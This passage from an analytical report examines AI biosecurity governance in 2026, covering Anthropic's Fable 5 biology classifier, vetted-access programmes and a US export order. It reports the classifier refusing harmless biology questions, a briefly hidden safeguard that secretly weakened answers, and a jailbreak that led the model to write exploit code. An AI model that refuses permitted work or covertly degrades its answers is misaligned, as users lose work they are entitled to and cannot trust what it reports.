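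Three outside organisations (SecureBio, Deloitte and the contractor Signature Science) helped build some of Anthropic's tests, according to *SecureBio*, a page of the same unofficial summary. This is different from checking what Anthropic concludes from the results. The same few organisations also appear throughout the evidence. SecureBio, for example, made the virology test, co-wrote the study by Zhang and colleagues, and advises developers. Zhang moved to OpenAI in June 2026.

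An outside reviewer with access to unpublished material can reach a different conclusion from the developer. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. That section was not about biology. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic apparently disclosed no independent assessment of its verdict on biological weapons, although the evidence for that verdict was at least as subjective. Companies have security reasons to keep some of the tests secret, but they can show them to a reviewer without publishing them.

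Anthropic disclosed that it had run 133 million conversations with contractors without its biology filters (The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). It used its own Claude Sonnet 5 to search them for misuse, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate tests of the system. Staff read those 62 and a sample of 30 others, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this, but the public has to take the findings largely on trust because the company discovered, investigated and judged the lapse itself.

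Public money may pay for better evidence. In autumn 2026 the UK set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million from the government and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times. Most of the lab's money could therefore come from two of the companies whose models most need independent testing.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic sets its thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it calls a "voluntary framework". Earlier versions required a set of protections at each threshold, and Anthropic pledged to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

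The new policy requires more in other respects. Anthropic must still address whether a model has crossed its thresholds. It must also regularly publish reports on the overall risk from all its models and explain how any significantly more capable model changes that risk.

The case for the change is reasonable. If one careful developer stops while its rivals continue, an attacker can use a rival's model, and the careful developer loses the influence and income that support its safety work. But a company with a comfortable lead gives up much less by pausing, so the promise mattered most when rivals would continue and keeping it would be hard.

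The change also meant that crossing a threshold no longer had a fixed consequence, at a time when the thresholds were becoming harder to apply. Two months later, in the Mythos Preview report, Anthropic called it "alarming" that the world was heading towards superhuman systems without stronger safety mechanisms across the industry. Anthropic's old pledge had never bound its competitors, and Anthropic could withdraw it without anyone else's consent.

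## Anthropic's block on biology questions in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic blocked almost every biology question in Claude Fable 5 when it released the model to the public on 9 June 2026. The company wrote the rule, applied it and later relaxed it, so this is an unusually clear case of a developer deciding alone what people may ask about biology.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the two versions of one model. Anthropic offers Mythos 5, which has some of the safeguards lifted, only to a small number of vetted partners. When users asked Fable 5 biology questions in June, the system passed the questions to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model. Opus 5 later replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 after a US export order of 12 June, and when the model returned around the start of July, the system still blocked basic biology questions.

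### Which questions the block stopped

One user posted a screenshot of Fable 5 declining the request "Tell me about mitochondria", according to Mint's *Anthropic’s new fable AI model is met with user backlash over restrictions*. In July, NDTV Profit (2026) collected similar complaints about blocked questions on how a caterpillar turns into a butterfly and on the top ten unanswered questions in cancer research. Screenshots like these show that the blocks happened but not how often, because few people post the questions that the model answered.

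In *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a pseudonymous tester reports putting 120 harmless multiple-choice questions to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. The questions came from MMLU, a set of exam questions that researchers often use to test AI models. Opus 4.8 answered all 120, while Fable 5's classifier blocked 43, including one about natural selection in giraffes. It blocked all 15 questions in high-school biology, 11 of 15 in virology, nine of 15 in college chemistry and eight of 15 in college medicine, but none of the 45 in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics.

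The test was small, and apparently nobody has reviewed it. The gap between high-school biology and virology could be chance, and the overall rate of 36% depends on which subjects the tester picked. But 15 blocks out of 15 are hard to explain unless the classifier was treating nearly anything biological as restricted, as Anthropic said it intended.

### Why Anthropic blocked so much

Anthropic had run classifiers to detect harmful chemical and biological requests since May 2025. It kept these for Fable 5 and added a much broader one. The *System card* for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 explains that the company was worried about well-resourced expert teams, because it thought the model could probably speed up their work on a new biological weapon and improve their chances of success. Such a team would presumably ask advanced research questions that could each look legitimate on their own.

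Anthropic got its strongest evidence from an exercise on protecting crops against an imaginary engineered disease. Six biologists, each paired with a specialist in using AI, had 16 hours to design a defence with the model's help. Two of the three teams with general microbiologists beat all three teams with experts in plant disease, which suggested to Anthropic that the model had cancelled out the experts' advantage. But there were only six teams, and none worked without the model for comparison. Anthropic repeated the exercise with five teams for the next model, Mythos 5.1. That model's *System card* reports that the experts came out slightly ahead this time, but the graders still could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. When Anthropic released the public version, Fable 5.1, in September, it kept the same biology safeguards as for Fable 5.

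The block is less effective against the most powerful attackers. In defending it, Anthropic cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain biological and chemical weapons programmes. Yet the June *System card* concedes that a sophisticated, determined state could have a significant chance of reaching the unrestricted model, for example by stealing its parameters. A thief could then run the stolen copy without the classifier. Anthropic did not think states were prioritising such attempts. The block is therefore most useful against people who are skilled enough to exploit advanced help but cannot steal the model.

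Blocking broadly also let Anthropic release the model weeks or months sooner, by its own estimate, than if it had waited for a more precise classifier. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing just over a week before the release. Anthropic therefore had commercial reasons not to wait as well as public-spirited ones. Biologists would have been using an Opus model either way, so the choice made little difference to them, while everyone else got the stronger model earlier.

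### How the classifier draws a boundary

Anthropic trains the classifier on examples that follow its written rules, and the classifier then has to classify questions that don't exactly match any example. Such a classifier typically gives each text a score, and the developer sets the score at which the classifier blocks it.

Anthropic divides biology content into four bands: clearly harmless, very likely innocent, dual-use, and clearly harmful. Its classifier is meant to block the last three. Anthropic blocks the very likely innocent band as a safety margin, in case a harmful request is disguised or the classifier makes a mistake. In June the margin was so wide that it included questions that were almost certainly harmless.

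According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifier checks everything the model reads, including files, web search results and its memory of the user. A harmless message can therefore be blocked because of something the user did not type. This may explain the experience of Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, who told Mint that Fable 5 refused even the word "hello". He suspected the biology in his chat history was the cause.

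### A worked example

In this invented example, people ask a model 10 million biology questions a day, 10 of which are malicious. The developer can choose between two classifiers. The broad one catches 95% of malicious questions and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. The narrow one catches 90% and wrongly flags 0.3%.

| Per day (invented figures) | Broad classifier | Narrow classifier |
|---|---|---|
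| Malicious questions caught, out of 10 | 9.5 | 9 |
| Malicious questions missed | 0.5 | 1 |
| Harmless questions blocked | about 200,000 | about 30,000 |
| Harmless questions blocked for each malicious one caught | about 21,000 | about 3,300 |

Both classifiers appear accurate, but almost everyone they block is innocent, because malicious questions are so rare. With the narrow classifier, the stronger model answers about 170,000 more harmless questions a day than with the broader one. It also answers one more malicious question every two days, which is about 340,000 extra harmless answers for each extra malicious one.

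An engineer who measured all these rates perfectly still wouldn't know which classifier to use, because the choice also depends on how the harm from one malicious answer compares with the benefit of 340,000 better answers to honest people. Suppose each better answer is worth 10 cents more than the weaker model's, or $34,000 in total. If one malicious answer in a million led to a trillion-dollar disaster, each would cost $1 million on average, and the broad classifier would be the better choice. If it were one in a billion, the average cost would be $1,000, and the narrow classifier would be better.

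No laboratory trial could distinguish a one-in-a-million chance from a one-in-a-billion chance. Even people who agreed on the chance could disagree about the prices. Some would give extra weight to avoiding a catastrophe, beyond its average cost, and others would object to pricing a cancer researcher's question at 10 cents. These are value judgements, and Anthropic's expertise in building classifiers gives it no special authority to make them for everyone else.

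The result also depends on how many attackers there are. If 1,000 of the 10 million questions were malicious, the narrow classifier would let through 50 more of them a day, and the gain would shrink to 3,400 harmless answers for each extra malicious question let through. Some attempts seem to be real. WDBO reported in September that Anthropic had reviewed misuse of its models between December 2025 and August 2026 and found unnamed actors attempting research that could have led to biological weapons. Anthropic said it had blocked researchers over such work, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. Neither account gives a rate that could replace the invented figure of 10, and Anthropic can count only the attempts it notices.

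This calculation leaves out two features of the real system. First, blocked questions fall back to Opus, so an honest user loses only the difference between the two models' answers, and an attacker still gets something, though Opus has its own safeguards. Second, an attacker can try again. If ten attempts were independent, the chance that at least one got through would be about 40% with the broad classifier and 65% with the narrow one. However, repeated flags might draw attention to the account, and building a weapon would take many correct answers.

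### The August revision

Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, and on 7 August it announced a retrained classifier. In Anthropic's own tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. People asking about lab results, symptoms or schoolwork could expect far fewer fallbacks, and healthcare professionals could get more help with clinical tasks.

Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, and pointed professionals towards vetted access. In October, the help page still advised against using Fable 5 or Fable 5.1 for such work. Constantin (2026) wrote in *'Access versus catastrophe'* that the first version had become a running joke. After the update, one observer joked that the model still refused to explain how babies are made.

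The 85% figure is the reduction in fallbacks, so 15 of every 100 earlier ones remained. Anthropic did not publish the original number of fallbacks or say how many of the remaining blocks were false positives. It also did not say how often either version of the classifier missed dangerous requests. It said only that it had verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful content and dual-use research.

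Without a miss rate, the share of dangerous requests that get through, outsiders cannot tell how much safety Anthropic gave up, if any. The company credits the improvement to a classifier that is better at telling harmless questions from dual-use ones, which is plausible given how crude the first version was. But a system that blocks almost everything misses very few dangerous requests, so even a much more discerning replacement could let more of them through.

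Anthropic says it redacts passages of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections. The full version goes to its full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers the earlier and narrower safeguards, was also redacted. It makes sense to hide which kinds of request get past a classifier, but publishing an overall miss rate would help an attacker much less.

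Even a low miss rate would apply only to the conversations that the classifier checks. The Next Web reported that the narrower classifiers did not run on contractors' chats for eleven months, until April 2026.

### What researchers objected to

Unutmaz told Mint that it was "a nightmare scenario" for one company to decide which questions people could ask. He was objecting to Anthropic's authority as well as its accuracy, so even a classifier that made no mistakes would not resolve his objection. Anthropic's reply mainly addressed accuracy and access. It called the early caution "necessary" and promised to reduce unnecessary blocks. It also planned to offer the model without these safeguards to the wider biology community, though Anthropic would still decide who qualified.

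One possible answer to Unutmaz is that a researcher who dislikes one company's rule can use another company's model. This works for a question about mitochondria, which any textbook can answer, but less well for advanced research. Anthropic justifies the block by saying that Fable 5 could give an attacker capabilities "they could not find anywhere else", and if that is true, an honest scientist might not find them elsewhere either.

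In *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post written while the model was offline, an anonymous biologist accused Anthropic of making strong claims about biological risk on poor public evidence. The biologist argued that anyone who wants to restrict a technology should have to show that it is unusually dangerous, and warned that if every new model had to have the same block, people could not ask about their own health or their university coursework.

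The complaint about evidence is partly fair. The 319-page June *System card* describes Anthropic's tests in detail, but the crop exercise involved six teams, and Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself. The proposed burden of proof is harder to accept. It suits products whose harms appear gradually, because a regulator can respond to the first injuries. With a pandemic, the first clear proof of harm might be the pandemic itself. But a developer could use the mere possibility of catastrophe to block almost any subject. A company that relies on that argument should at least say how large it thinks the risk is and what evidence would persuade it to relax the rule.

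The biologist also doubted that more reasoning power would speed up medicine much, because progress depends on slow experiments with living things. If experiments are the bottleneck, an attacker gains less from the model than Anthropic fears, and honest researchers lose less when they cannot use it.

Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", Goldman reported.

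### Notice

Anthropic told users about the biology block from the start. Its apps show a notice when the model switches and a label naming the model that wrote the answer. Developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal with a category attached, unless they have set up a fallback.

The notice was less clear in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the tool recorded the switch in a separate log, so people evaluating Fable 5 had to search the logs to find out which answers had come from Opus 4.8. The tester with the 120 exam questions, who also used Claude Code, got a misleading error message stating that a question about giraffes "appears to violate our Usage Policy".

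Anthropic at first did not tell users when it restricted answers on a different subject, building the most advanced AI models. When Fable 5 detected a request for help with this, it was to give a deliberately weakened answer. The original system card, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, listed methods such as altering the user's prompt and using "steering vectors", which adjust the signals inside the model. Anthropic expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

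The secret limit drew fierce criticism. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling", according to Goldman. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said the limit greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to develop an AI scientist, complained that it would also hurt people building AI to study cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

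Anthropic reversed the policy within 48 hours and apologised. Flagged requests about AI development would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, as biology questions did. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the company said it had preferred a hidden safeguard because it could be ready sooner and target a narrower set of requests, with very few false positives. A visible safeguard takes longer, it said, because people can probe it and so it has to be robust.

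Anthropic warned that being open about the block might lead to more false positives. In science, openness is probably still worthwhile. Researchers who don't know that a weaker model wrote an answer may plan an experiment around it. If they do know, they can check the answer, look elsewhere or complain about the block.

### Explanation and appeal

According to NDTV Profit, the notice that blocked users saw in July said the safeguards were "intentionally broad right now" and might flag safe work. It did not identify the rule or the words responsible. Anthropic has good reason to be vague, because a precise explanation would help an attacker reword the request. But the classifier also scans files and memory, so an honest user may not know where to look for the trigger. Anthropic could say whether it was in the message or in stored material without helping attackers much.

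Anthropic's help page lists only one way to complain about a wrongly blocked biology question, a "Send feedback" button. Anthropic uses the reports to improve the safeguards, but does not promise a reply, a deadline or a fresh decision on the individual case. Users can edit the message and try again, or switch back to Fable 5 in the same conversation, although the original question is still there and may trigger the classifier again.

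Anthropic charges some users for a request even if the biology classifier stops it before the model has produced any output. It does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It doesn't charge for cybersecurity questions blocked at the same point. As of September 2026, Anthropic justifies the difference by saying that biology is among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates, but it doesn't state the rates. If Opus then answers the blocked question, Anthropic charges for that separately.

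In the H5N1 dispute, the authors could go back to the board and Erasmus Medical Center could go to court, but a biologist blocked by Fable 5 has no comparable way to contest the decision. Public complaint helped change Anthropic's policy on hidden safeguards within two days, but it works best for people with many followers or a reporter's attention, while a student whose coursework triggers the classifier has only the feedback button.

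## Vetted access to AI models for biologists

A professional virologist whose questions Fable 5 blocks can apply for vetted access, where the developer assesses the person and their institution as well as the question. OpenAI and Anthropic both run such programmes for biology. OpenAI alone decides who gets into its programme. Anthropic chose its first participants with the US government and has not explained how they divided the work.

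Vetting makes the stronger model safer to offer because a smaller share of its users are attackers. Suppose, with invented figures, that one applicant in 100,000 is an attacker, and that the developer turns away nine in ten attackers but also one in five honest applicants. About one in 800,000 approved users would then be an attacker, an eightfold improvement. But the improvement would disappear if the stronger model made an attacker more than eight times as likely to succeed. That could happen because anyone who passes a check designed for professional biologists probably has some training, and Nelson thought trained people may gain more from AI than novices do.

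### Applying to OpenAI

OpenAI's first scheme offered a less restricted service only to select institutions that had service agreements with the company. OpenAI described the scheme in *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, a notice written around the time it released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, and admitted there that its standard safeguards could cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

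By September 2026 an organisation without a signed agreement could also apply for access. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* covers the company's mainline models, which it offers to everybody. Someone with authority to act for the organisation fills in the form, proves their identity and affiliation, and describes research that fits its mission. OpenAI can ask for more documents before it approves the application or at any time afterwards.

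The organisation must also confirm that staff can report misconduct, for example anonymously, and that it has basic controls against insider threats, such as periodic access reviews and, where appropriate, background checks. It must name a person to watch for these threats and oversee use of the programme. These are mostly self-attestations, like those DNA suppliers made under the 2024 framework, but giving false information is a material breach of contract.

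An approved organisation may use the models only for the work in its application. Many kinds of work are permitted, including vaccine development, genomics, public health, supervised teaching and "life-sciences diligence", which presumably means investors examining a biotech company. But OpenAI apparently doesn't list which questions it unblocks for these users and which it still refuses, so a laboratory can't tell in advance whether approval would get its questions answered.

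An approved organisation must report any suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours. OpenAI can suspend or end access "in its sole discretion" without a refund, and can change the terms by posting new ones on its website. The terms include no appeal. If someone uses the organisation's credentials in breach of the terms and a third party claims damages, the organisation must cover OpenAI's costs, unless it is a government body that the law bars from agreeing to do so.

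GPT-Rosalind, a model that OpenAI built for life-science research, has a separate and stricter application. According to OpenAI's *Request access*, in July 2026 the model was in a "research preview" for eligible institutions. Applicants had to show that they did legitimate research with a clear public benefit, had secure computer systems, and met much the same governance requirements as for the mainline models. An institution could give access only to people with a defined and approved need, and had to withdraw it promptly when the need ended. The person who submitted the form also went through a government ID check. A member of OpenAI's staff reviewed each application. Because the release was limited, an institution that wasn't accepted might be eligible later.

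In both programmes, OpenAI vets the organisation and its contact person, and the organisation largely decides which of its scientists use the model. This saves OpenAI from investigating thousands of people, but the quality of the vetting then depends on the university's or company's own controls, which OpenAI knows mainly from what the applicant tells it.

### Rosalind Biodefense

OpenAI also gives GPT-Rosalind to people working on defences against outbreaks and biological attacks. In *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, OpenAI offers to pay for access and help approved developers launch tools, such as those for early detection, outbreak modelling and screening. One of the first recipients, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, builds software that screens DNA orders by what the sequences do.

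OpenAI also gave access to selected public health and biodefence teams in the US government and allied governments. It named Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs and tests possible treatments for new threats, and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which planned to use the model to screen altered enzymes. A third partner is the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international body that funds vaccines. Governments are customers in this scheme, and OpenAI mentions no role for them in approving other applicants.

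There is a good case for giving defenders access first, since their work benefits people who never use the model. But defensive work can still be risky, because characterising a new threat, one of the Applied Physics Laboratory's aims, can require the same knowledge as creating one. Even approved defenders therefore need supervision.

### Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program

Anthropic announced its plan for vetted access along with the block on biology in June 2026. The Decoder reported at the time that selected researchers would get Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its cybersecurity safeguards. On 27 August, eleven weeks after the block began, Anthropic said it had enrolled the first participants.

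Anthropic first planned to remove the biology safeguards for participants in the programme, but it seems to have replaced them with looser ones. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, participants get Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 but with "safeguards designed for professional research and development activities". All other safeguards remain in place. Anthropic has apparently not published which biology requests the looser safeguards still block.

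Anthropic's programme at first admitted only selected US organisations, by invitation, R&D World reported in September. Later that month, others could leave their details on a form, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos access*, and wait to hear whether their organisation might be eligible. By late November, life scientists could apply through the programme for a newer model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic had apparently still not published entry criteria as detailed as OpenAI's.

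Anthropic's rare-disease research grants offered another possible route to access, though applications closed on 2 August. Anthropic told applicants that projects likely to trigger the biology classifiers "may be eligible for exemptions". A small laboratory with a grant might therefore get an exemption that a larger one without a grant could not.

By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to monitor for misuse. It is introducing a system that keeps the records on the customer's own infrastructure. Anthropic's automated monitoring still runs, but the customer does any human review by default. Drug companies have good reason to want this, because their prompts may contain unpatented molecules. The system is less reassuring if a customer's own employees misuse the model, because the company would be investigating its own staff.

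Thirty days is also short compared with the eight years that certified DNA suppliers must keep records under the November policy. Someone could take months to get from a model's advice to a working organism. An investigator who found the organism could trace the DNA order, but the ordinary record of the conversations might be gone.

### Who approves the names

Anthropic said in September that it had enrolled its first participants "in partnership with the US government". The government's role could be anything from advising on the entry rules to holding a veto over each applicant. The company has apparently not identified the agency involved, the legal basis for the agency's role or the grounds on which the agency might object to an applicant.

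Some evidence suggests that the government did more than advise. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, only a set of US organisations could use it, and Anthropic said it was "coordinating with the US government" to bring in more partners at home and abroad. Earlier in the summer, after the June export order, Anthropic had restored the previous model to a set of US organisations only once the government approved. The government could therefore decide whether whole groups of users had access, but this evidence doesn't show that officials read individual biologists' applications.

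A government can know things about an applicant that a company can't, such as intelligence on a front company for a foreign weapons programme. If officials object on such grounds, they may be unable to explain why, which makes any appeal difficult. But at present a rejected biologist may not even learn whether Anthropic or the government turned them down, and so may not know where to appeal.

### The licence to hold a dangerous pathogen

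The United States already vets people who work with dangerous pathogens and toxins, under the Federal Select Agent Program. A laboratory that wants to hold a listed pathogen or toxin must register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Department of Agriculture. The FBI checks everyone who will have access. Approval lasts for up to three years, and government inspectors visit the laboratory.

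Federal law requires that applicants be refused on grounds that include a conviction for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, unlawful drug use, fugitive status, and citizenship of a country the US government lists as a sponsor of terrorism, though this last ground doesn't apply to permanent US residents. Applicants can read these grounds before they apply, and those who are refused can appeal in writing.

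| | Select Agent Program | OpenAI's two programmes | Anthropic's programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | CDC or the Department of Agriculture, after an FBI check | OpenAI | Anthropic, with a US government role it has not specified |
| Who goes through the check | The laboratory and every person with access | The organisation and its contact person | "Vetted individuals and organizations", by a method it has not described |
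| Grounds for refusal | Set out in law and regulations | General criteria on the application pages | Apparently unpublished |
| Way to contest a refusal | Written appeal | None in the published terms | Apparently none published |

Published grounds for exclusion can still be unfair. The citizenship rule excludes innocent scientists because of their nationality, and a private company might judge the same people more sensibly. Criminal record checks also do little to identify someone with a grievance but a clean history. The FBI concluded that a scientist who worked with anthrax at a US Army laboratory sent the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people.

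The pathogen licence would also be hard to apply directly to AI. Inspectors can check a freezer's contents against a list, but an approved user of a model can pass on an answer without leaving anything for an inspector to check. Most biologists never handle a listed pathogen, so a developer that accepted only registered laboratories would exclude nearly all of cancer research. A developer could still adopt the licence's procedure by publishing its grounds for refusal, giving a reason whenever security allows it, and having someone who did not make the original decision hear appeals. It could do all of this without revealing how its classifiers work.

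### Small laboratories, start-ups and poorer countries

A large university already has a compliance office, a misconduct hotline and security staff, and can complete OpenAI's form by describing them. A start-up with four employees can't easily separate the person who monitors access from the people who use it. It may also hesitate to promise to cover the costs of a claim against OpenAI. A researcher with no institution can't meet the requirement of an organisational affiliation.

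Some of this unfairness reflects a real difference in risk, since a laboratory is harder to supervise when nobody else reviews its work. But the criteria measure administration more directly than danger. Judging by the anthrax case, the size of an institution is a poor guide to the intentions of its staff.

Nationality matters more in Anthropic's programme than in OpenAI's. OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense is open to qualified applicants globally, though most of the partners it named are American. Anthropic began with US organisations and said it wanted to add international ones as quickly as possible. Scientists tracking an outbreak in Indonesia or Uganda could resent American drug companies getting the best tools first. The NSABB had feared similar resentment over the H5N1 findings.

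Money is a smaller obstacle. Mythos 5.2 costs from $8 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $40 per million output tokens. In August, Anthropic offered scientists worldwide 10,000 free or discounted seats and credits of up to $50,000 per project. The seats are for academic and nonprofit laboratories, so start-ups don't qualify. The offer also didn't lift the block, so biologists and chemists who accepted it were still limited to Opus.

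Mythos 5.1 designed proteins to attach to 12 chosen targets in the body, an early step in making many drugs. Anthropic reported that nearly half the designs worked when two outside organisations tested them in the laboratory, compared with a typical 10 to 15%. On that evidence, a start-up without access to the model could fall well behind a competitor that has it.

Later results suggest a smaller gap. In a protein-design test that Anthropic reported in November, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, while Opus 5.5, which doesn't require vetting, scored 82.6% and beat the older Mythos 5.1. Anthropic ran Opus without its safeguards for that test, so ordinary users may get worse results. Still, if public models catch up this quickly, exclusion from the programme may only delay a laboratory by months on some tasks, though such a delay can matter a great deal in a patent race or an epidemic.

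### The developer as a competitor

Anthropic also does biology itself. In *Claude accelerates protein design*, it published results that it had obtained partly with Mythos while life-science research was blocked for users of its most capable model. In September, Reuters reported in *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* that the company had built a laboratory for physical experiments in the San Francisco Bay Area. Anthropic's head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, confirmed this and compared the company's approach to that of most biotech companies. A spokesperson later said the laboratory was not specifically for drug discovery.

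A developer has safety reasons to try a model on real biology before letting others do so. But a biotech company that applies for access may have to describe its plans to a possible rival, which can then delay or refuse the application. No evidence has emerged that Anthropic has used its position this way. If it had, an applicant would have trouble proving it, because Anthropic has not published its criteria or its decisions.

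Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published how many biologists have applied for access, how many it has refused or how long applicants wait. OpenAI chose which partners to name as examples, and Anthropic's 10,000 seats are places in a discount plan, so neither shows how many applicants get access. Publishing these figures yearly, by country and type of institution, would show whether small or foreign laboratories fare worse, and would be of little use to an attacker.

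## The US export order against Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using it or Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. It restored general access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

The government acted because of a jailbreak that affected cybersecurity, not biology. Some accounts, such as one by Tech Jack Solutions, wrongly treat the order as a biosecurity matter. The case is still relevant to biology because a public body overruled a developer's judgement of its own safeguards, and it could use the same power to overrule a developer's judgement of its biology safeguards.

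### From the release to the shutdown

Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards work much like its biology block. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the release without finding a "universal" jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had also approved the launch (iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

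On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon told officials that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power. At first only unnamed sources reported this, and Amazon would say only that governments often seek its advice on security. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later confirmed that the order had followed an Amazon report. The researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find weaknesses in software, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a weakness.

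Other details of Amazon's role still rest on unnamed sources. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, cites reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, gave the warning himself, and says it is unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to test the model. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

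### What officials asked for and what Anthropic saw

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the government's account on X, writing that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Unnamed officials told Axios that they had spent hours on Friday trying to persuade the company. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), which also relies on unnamed officials, reports that officials had consulted the National Security Agency about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof".

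A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without details. The government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m. Anthropic said publicly that the government had given it only verbal evidence, although the company had also reviewed a demonstration and a report that it believed had prompted the order. A source close to the company denied that Anthropic had ever refused to fix the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026).

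These accounts conflict less than they seem to. According to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic*, Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing the model. Officials could describe that as a refusal, and Anthropic could truthfully say that it had never refused a repair. The two sides disagreed about whether the model should stay online while the company investigated.

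The government may also have had a concern that it didn't mention. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited one unnamed source who said officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House never raised this in conversations about the jailbreak and the controls. If the suspicion influenced the decision, Anthropic had no chance to respond to it.

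### How using a model became an export

Export law covers sending goods, software and technical information abroad. It can also apply when nothing leaves the country. If a company in California shows controlled technology to a foreign colleague in the same office, the law counts this as a "deemed export" to the colleague's home country. Citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons. The order therefore applied to an engineer on a work visa in San Francisco as well as to a customer in Paris.

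Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Such letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. Commerce has often used them to restrict chip sales to particular buyers in China, but this one was unprecedented in its breadth, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic disobeyed (News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026)).

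The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second is a regulation on items that might be diverted to military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The second ground does not easily justify a ban on every foreign person, including citizens of US allies.

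Using a model also probably doesn't count as receiving an export. The user types a question and gets an answer, while the model's parameters stay on Anthropic's servers. Commerce said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

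Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal framework plausible on its face and suggested a better argument for the government. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so a dangerous answer might itself be an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that the letter restricted the models and did not specify which controlled items their answers would help to make. Dutch officials could read the flu paper for which their government required a licence, but Commerce was restricting answers that the models had not yet written.

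Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

### Why Anthropic could not separate its users

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. A user's location would not have established it, since foreign nationals live in the United States and Americans live abroad. Mondaq (2026) points out that the restriction could also cover foreign employees who reached the models through their employer's software. There, Anthropic might see only the employer's account. Because a mistake could bring criminal penalties, switching the models off was the safest way to comply.

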